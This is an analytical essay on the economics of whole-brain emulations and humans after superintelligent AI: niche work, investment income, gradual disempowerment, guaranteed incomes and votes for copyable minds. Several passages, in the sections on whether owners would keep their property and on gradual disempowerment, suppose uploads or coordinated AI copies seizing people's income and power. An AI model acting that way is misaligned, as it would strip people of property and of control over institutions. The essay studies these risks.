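Susskind separates work that people would like a human to do from work that they think a human ought to do. Sentencing a criminal may be the second kind, even if an AI would sentence more consistently. Higher quality doesn't fully answer the objection to AI sentencing, because the objection is about who has the right to punish. Quality would probably matter more in small cases. A driver contesting a parking fine might be glad of an instant and accurate ruling from a machine.

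An emulated judge would understand what prison means to a person, but her rulings would be unusually easy to rig. An operator who wanted an acquittal could hold the hearing in front of a hundred copies of her and announce the verdict of one that acquitted. To prevent this, a court would need to control the hardware and record every run. Or it could avoid the problem by having a biological judge check and sign rulings drafted by an AI.

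Voters may similarly want a representative who has to live under the laws she passes. Biological voters might not trust an emulation to fund hospitals, because she would never need one. If emulations could vote, they might want an emulation to represent them for the same reason. An imitation would be little use as a judge or a representative, because the public needs someone it can hold responsible. But the law fixes the number of judges and parliamentary seats, so few emulations could ever hold these jobs.

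### When a niche would survive

Suppose a buyer would pay *v* dollars more for an hour with an emulation than for the best AI alternative, after allowing for any difference in quality. If the emulation costs *c*<sub>E</sub> an hour to run and the AI costs *c*<sub>A</sub>, the emulation can get the work only if

*v* ≥ *c*<sub>E</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>

The emulation costs $40,000 an hour and the AI $32, so the buyer has to value the difference between them at $39,968 an hour. Cheaper chips would lower that premium, although the ratio between the two costs would stay the same. If hardware became 200 times cheaper, the emulation would cost $200 an hour and the AI 16 cents, so a premium of about $200 would be enough. The widow's ten minutes a week would then cost about $1,700 a year.

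Conditions other than price also have to hold. The buyer has to accept the emulation as the right person, or at least as human, and be able to check that it isn't a language model. Biological humans and cheap imitations must not be good enough to replace it. Somebody also has to limit the number of copies, or competition among them will push their pay down to the cost of the hardware.

The need to limit copies creates a problem for anyone who hopes that a taste for human company will support emulations in general. Trammell shows how strong the effect of such a taste could be for biological humans. He supposes that a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods *K* and human work *L* is

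*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>)

Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human workers, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. In a competitive market, prices follow the value of the last unit. With one unit of each, buyers spend 9% of their money on human work. If the supply of machine-made goods grows to ten units while human work stays at one, that share rises to 99%, because only human work is still scarce.

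His example can be extended to emulations that buyers fully accept as human. Their owners can copy them, so *L* grows too. If it also reaches ten units, the share spent on human work falls back to 9%. Human company pays well only while it is scarce, so the more readily buyers accept emulations, the less each emulation can earn. Biological carers and performers would lose income as well.

Trammell doesn't expect the share to stay high even without emulations. Enjoying human work takes time, and an hour spent at a play can't be spent on something an AI may have made far more enjoyable. Similarly, he argues, most people wouldn't ride a horse to work even if the ride were free. In a comment on Imas's essay, he adds that rich people have bought more human performance than poor people since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they still spend almost nothing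 on performers, presumably because people kept inventing other things to buy. Imas replies that cheap factory goods displaced craftsmen while most households were still poor, and that people may return to human work once their other wants are met. Both accounts fit the past, but Imas's prediction depends on the trend reversing, while Trammell's doesn't.

Even a large niche for human work might employ few people. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation add up to less than 0.6% of GDP, according to Trammell, who also warns that a few top entertainers could take most of what people spend on human work. A biological star can sing at only one wedding at a time, which leaves some weddings for lesser singers. Copies of an emulated star could sing at a thousand weddings on the same evening, for any couples who could pay for the hardware and didn't mind that she was also performing elsewhere.

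## If neither people nor their copies are needed as workers, how could they take part in the economy?

Biological humans and emulations could take part in an economy run mostly by AI much as retired people do now. Without earning wages, they could own assets, buy things, vote and receive government payments. They would be less secure than today's pensioners, who live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whose taxes help fund pensions. After superintelligence, almost everyone would be retired at once, and emulations could add to their number by copying themselves.

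### Living on investments

In his Extropy essay, Hanson advises people to own a little of everything before wages fall. They might even sell shares in their future wages while those shares are still worth something, and put the money into mutual funds. His advice is meant to prepare readers for emulations, but in a footnote he recommends the same steps in case AI comes first.

Fast growth would let people live on smaller savings. At a 4% return, a person needs savings of 25 times her yearly spending. If the economy doubled every year and her investments kept up, she would need only one year's spending. The emulated lawyer, at $40,000 an hour, would then need about $350 million instead of nearly $9 billion. Someone with no savings would still have no investment income, however fast the economy grew.

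People could find it difficult to keep up with such an economy, since much of the growth might come from companies that don't exist yet or never sell shares to the public. A reader raises a similar problem in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay about whether people would lose control of an AI economy. The author replies that people could have AIs invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today. A good AI adviser would help, but it couldn't buy part of a company whose founders wouldn't sell any of it.

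Hanson says people who don't want to be copied should expect their descendants to be "a rich but marginalized lineage". Matthew Barnett similarly expects that, with AI, people will become economically obsolete peacefully, with enough time to prepare for a comfortable retirement. Like pensioners, they would still trade property and government benefits for goods. AIs and people who upgraded their minds would end up with most of the wealth and political influence, and anyone who wanted to join them could upload.

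Uploading would bring in no wage and add a running cost, so until hardware is very cheap, only a rich person could retire as an upload.

Most people don't own enough to retire on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that the government didn't have to vote on again each year. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a similar plan to buy all citizens a portfolio of shares when they turn eighteen, with a temporary ban on selling so that they don't spend it all at once. These rules protect people from their own bad decisions, but they also make it harder to move the money if the fund or the government proves untrustworthy.

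### Customers without wages

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, expects a shortage of customers, because firms would produce more while fewer people could afford to buy anything. The argument starts from a model in which the wage is

*w* = β*A*(*K* + *K*<sub>AGI</sub>)<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>β−1</sup>

Here *K*<sub>AGI</sub> is capital in the form of AI, and *L* is human labour. Stiefenhofer concludes that the wage *w* falls to zero as firms stop hiring and *L* shrinks to zero. But β − 1 is negative, so *w* in this equation rises without limit as *L* shrinks. Korinek and Suh's model better supports the idea that wages could collapse.

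The shortage of customers is doubtful too. What firms don't pay in wages goes to their owners, who can spend or invest it. If a thousand workers each lose $30,000 a year and one shareholder gains $30 million, supermarkets lose business and the builders of data centres may gain some. Sales could fall for a while if owners held the money as cash, but the lasting change would be in what firms make and who they make it for. Stiefenhofer's remedies (a basic income, public or cooperative ownership of AI, and higher taxes on AI capital) would still help the thousand workers.

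Biological humans with money would still buy food and housing, which would sustain farming and housebuilding whether people or machines did the work. Emulations would mostly buy computing, which AI companies want anyway, so their spending would have less effect on what the economy produces.

People also need to know what they want if their spending is to give them influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AIs made most films, books and news, they would have to please the humans who paid for them. The same reader answers that culture shapes what people want, and cites anonymous social media accounts whose owners have hardly any money but influence some very rich people. The essay's author replies that humans would own the AIs that made the culture. That ownership would protect the owners' influence better than their customers'.

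### Would owners keep what they own?

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls Hanson's picture of biological humans living on investments too optimistic. It predicts, without explaining how, that "hypersmart" uploads would find a way to take all of that income. People would then survive only if the uploads gave them some kind of welfare.

Hanson had already replied to this sort of worry in 1994. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know the blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting emulations live, work, lend and borrow among ordinary people, and warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

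His reply is less convincing for an economy run by superintelligent AI. Short people are unsure who would be attacked next, whereas a million copies of one AI would know who belonged to their group. Tall and short people also depend on each other's work, but the AIs wouldn't depend on anyone else's. They could also take people's income legally, without a revolt, through a new tax or higher management fees.

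Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might continue at their historical rate, but measured in the faster time of digital minds. Suppose a typical country seizes private wealth once a century (an invented figure). If history ran five times faster, that would happen every twenty years, or four times in an eighty-year life. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would happen about every five weeks. Politics might not speed up nearly that much, because armies still take time to move and factories take time to build. But a person planning to live on investments for sixty years could be ruined by a single seizure, so Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need an extremely stable peace and strong legal protection.

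Theft would threaten emulations more than biological humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an army that massacres a human population destroys what those people would have produced, whereas an attacker who deletes or replaces digital minds can still use the computers. The chips that run the lawyer's copy would earn a thief $40,000 an hour. A biological owner who lost her shares would still have her body, but a thief could also take the copy itself, which Bostrom and Shulman compare to kidnapping.

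### When institutions no longer need people

Owners need a government willing to enforce their rights, but in 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments might gradually stop serving people, even if no AI seizes power. They called this "gradual disempowerment". In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument as follows. AI replaces people first as workers and then as economic decision-makers. AI-made content transforms culture, and governments come to rely on AI until they work efficiently but leave citizens no real part in decisions.

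The political part of the argument depends on what governments need from their citizens. A government that relies on income tax has reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, and one that may have to fight a war has reason to keep them loyal. A government that could tax a few AI companies and defend itself with machines would lose those reasons to look after its citizens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. Humans would still own the capital. Competition might push AIs' wages down to the cost of their computing, leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax any wages above that at more than 50%. A small group of owners and officials would probably become very powerful. The essay's rough guess is that, even if AI reliably did what people wanted, the risk of every human losing power would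 be about a tenth of the risk of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

For anyone outside the small group, these outcomes could feel much the same. The reader who doubted that people could keep up by investing also points out that property and taxes depend on the state. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has long had little say over it. Another reader objects that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The essay's author adds that people's incomes already depend completely on the state. That is true, but the state now also depends on people's work, and then it no longer would.

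*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving every person a loyal AI adviser would help only a little, because companies and states pursue goals too. In its invented example, people have 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states have 20% each. Companies and states can also use AI, so giving everyone an adviser wouldn't necessarily increase people's share.

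Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who saw their influence disappearing would organise against it, possibly long before AI could replace them. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

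People would probably resist, but the timing matters a great deal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so biological workers have the most bargaining power before AI replaces them. Emulations that arrived after human-level AI would never have had that power and would depend on rights that other people had already won.

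### A guaranteed income for minds that can copy themselves

A guaranteed income for biological humans could become easy to afford. If the economy doubled every year, there would be far more for each of them even if their number doubled every twenty years. But Bostrom argues that a government that guaranteed every emulation an income and let emulations copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

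Suppose a government promises $1,000 a year to every mind, and one emulation and all its copies double their number every week. After *n* weeks, the government owes them

$1,000 × 2<sup>*n*</sup> a year

By week 37 this is more than $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. If output doubled every month, as Hanson expected, the family would reach the limit only about eleven weeks later. In practice, chips would run out first, so the government would have to break its promise even sooner.

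Settling other planets wouldn't help for long. A civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Between its hundredth and two-hundredth year, that volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

It also wouldn't help if almost every emulation chose not to make copies. If one in a million doubled its numbers every month and the rest never copied themselves, its copies would outnumber all the others after twenty months. Bostrom gives the Hutterites, a religious group whose women have averaged nine children, as a slow human example of the same process. In Shulman and Bostrom's words, this kind of growth would make claims on public money "effectively insatiable".

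One of several proposed remedies, from Bostrom's book as summarised in *Superintelligence 17*, is for new minds to get their resources from their parents instead of from a common pool. If an emulation cost $350 a year to run, each copy would need an endowment of $8,750 at a 4% return. An emulation with $1 million could make 113 copies before it and its copies were all down to that minimum. This protects the public budget, but poor emulations could never make copies, and some copies would lose their endowments. The government would then have to let a copy stop running because of somebody else's bad investment, or rescue it and bring back the guarantee of public support.

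Governments could also limit copying directly, but they would need to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind to search a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. Encryption might still hide some copies, and the government would have to decide what to do with an illegal copy that had done nothing wrong. Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, though he admits that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. But after superintelligence, most copies would earn no wages to tax.

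Bostrom's most drastic remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could stop minds that copied themselves quickly from moving to wherever the rules were weakest. But if it made a serious mistake or fell under the control of a few people, there would be no rival power to stop it. A guaranteed income doesn't seem to require anything like this, because one country could refuse to pay for copies made elsewhere. Bostrom proposes a singleton to deal with a larger danger, that competition would eventually favour minds that had lost everything people value.

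The "citizen unit" proposal would give a person and all their copies one income to share. This would be simpler and would keep the total cost fixed, but a copy would get poorer through no fault of its own if the others kept multiplying.

### Votes for copies

Copying causes the same trouble for elections. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks how much of democracy could or should survive in a world of copies. If every mind had a vote, a rich candidate could copy one loyal supporter a hundred million times and run the copies for an hour on election day. At $40,000 per copy for the hour, the plan would cost $4 trillion and need far more chips than exist. If running an emulation became a million times cheaper, the plan would cost $4 million, much less than an American presidential campaign.

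A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* says many people believe that everyone should be able to vote, almost everyone should be able to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. It is hard to keep all three if people can be copied cheaply. Bostrom and Shulman similarly conclude that societies will have to change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the creation of minds. They also suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them.

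Another commenter expects people to avoid the problem by not counting virtual minds as persons. That would protect biological voters' influence in elections, but it would also take the vote away from an emulation that had never copied itself and had voted all its life before the scan.

A fixed vote for each original person would be fairer. Hanson thinks large families of copies could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature. But copies grow apart, and after fifty years two copies of the lawyer might disagree about everything yet have to share one vote. The rule also doesn't cover new digital minds that weren't copied from a person. Biological humans wouldn't face these difficulties as voters, since they take about eighteen years to produce a new voter, but they would still need a government that obeyed the result.

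### What an idle emulation would cost

An emulation that didn't have to compete for work could live very cheaply once hardware was cheap enough. If the running cost fell a millionfold, from $40,000 an hour to 4 cents, a year at human speed would cost about $350. That is less than a dollar a day, too little to feed and house a biological human in a rich country. A millionfold fall takes about twenty halvings, or forty years if prices halve every two years.

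Running more slowly might reduce the yearly bill further. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. Let *m* be the share of the cost that goes on memory at human speed, and let *s* be the emulation's speed compared with a person's. A year then costs

$350 × (*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*)

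Running an emulation at a tenth of human speed cuts the bill to about $67 if memory is a tenth of the cost, but only to about $319 if memory is nine tenths. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation needs most of its chips to hold its synapses, so slowing down would save very little on such hardware. To save more, an operator would have to keep the data on cheaper storage and let several slow emulations take turns on one set of chips.

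An emulation run at a tenth of human speed would experience about five weeks per calendar year. Running it would cost less per calendar year, but at least as much per year of experience as at human speed. It would benefit mainly from investment returns. At a 4% return, its savings would grow by 48% over the ten calendar years it took to experience one year.

Cheap emulations could be a problem for biological humans who depend on transfers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If energy were scarce, they say, this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. Voters might reject that argument, but it would come up whenever a government had to cut its budget.

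Emulations could be affordable without being economically important. A billion idle emulations at $350 each would cost $350 billion a year, or 0.35% of a $100 trillion economy. After ten more doublings of output, their share would be about 0.0003%. They could live comfortably on that and still fail the income test by a wide margin, and the economy would hardly change if they all stopped running.

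A few people and copies might matter because they owned much more than they needed. If the lawyer's copy held a tenth of a large AI company, her vote would count whether running her cost $350 a year or $350 million. To vote well, she would have to follow what the company was doing, but at a tenth of human speed, each three-month quarter would seem to her like about nine days. A biological shareholder would have more time, but probably still too little to check decisions that AIs made in seconds. Both would need an AI to watch the company for them, and their influence would depend on how faithfully it followed their wishes.
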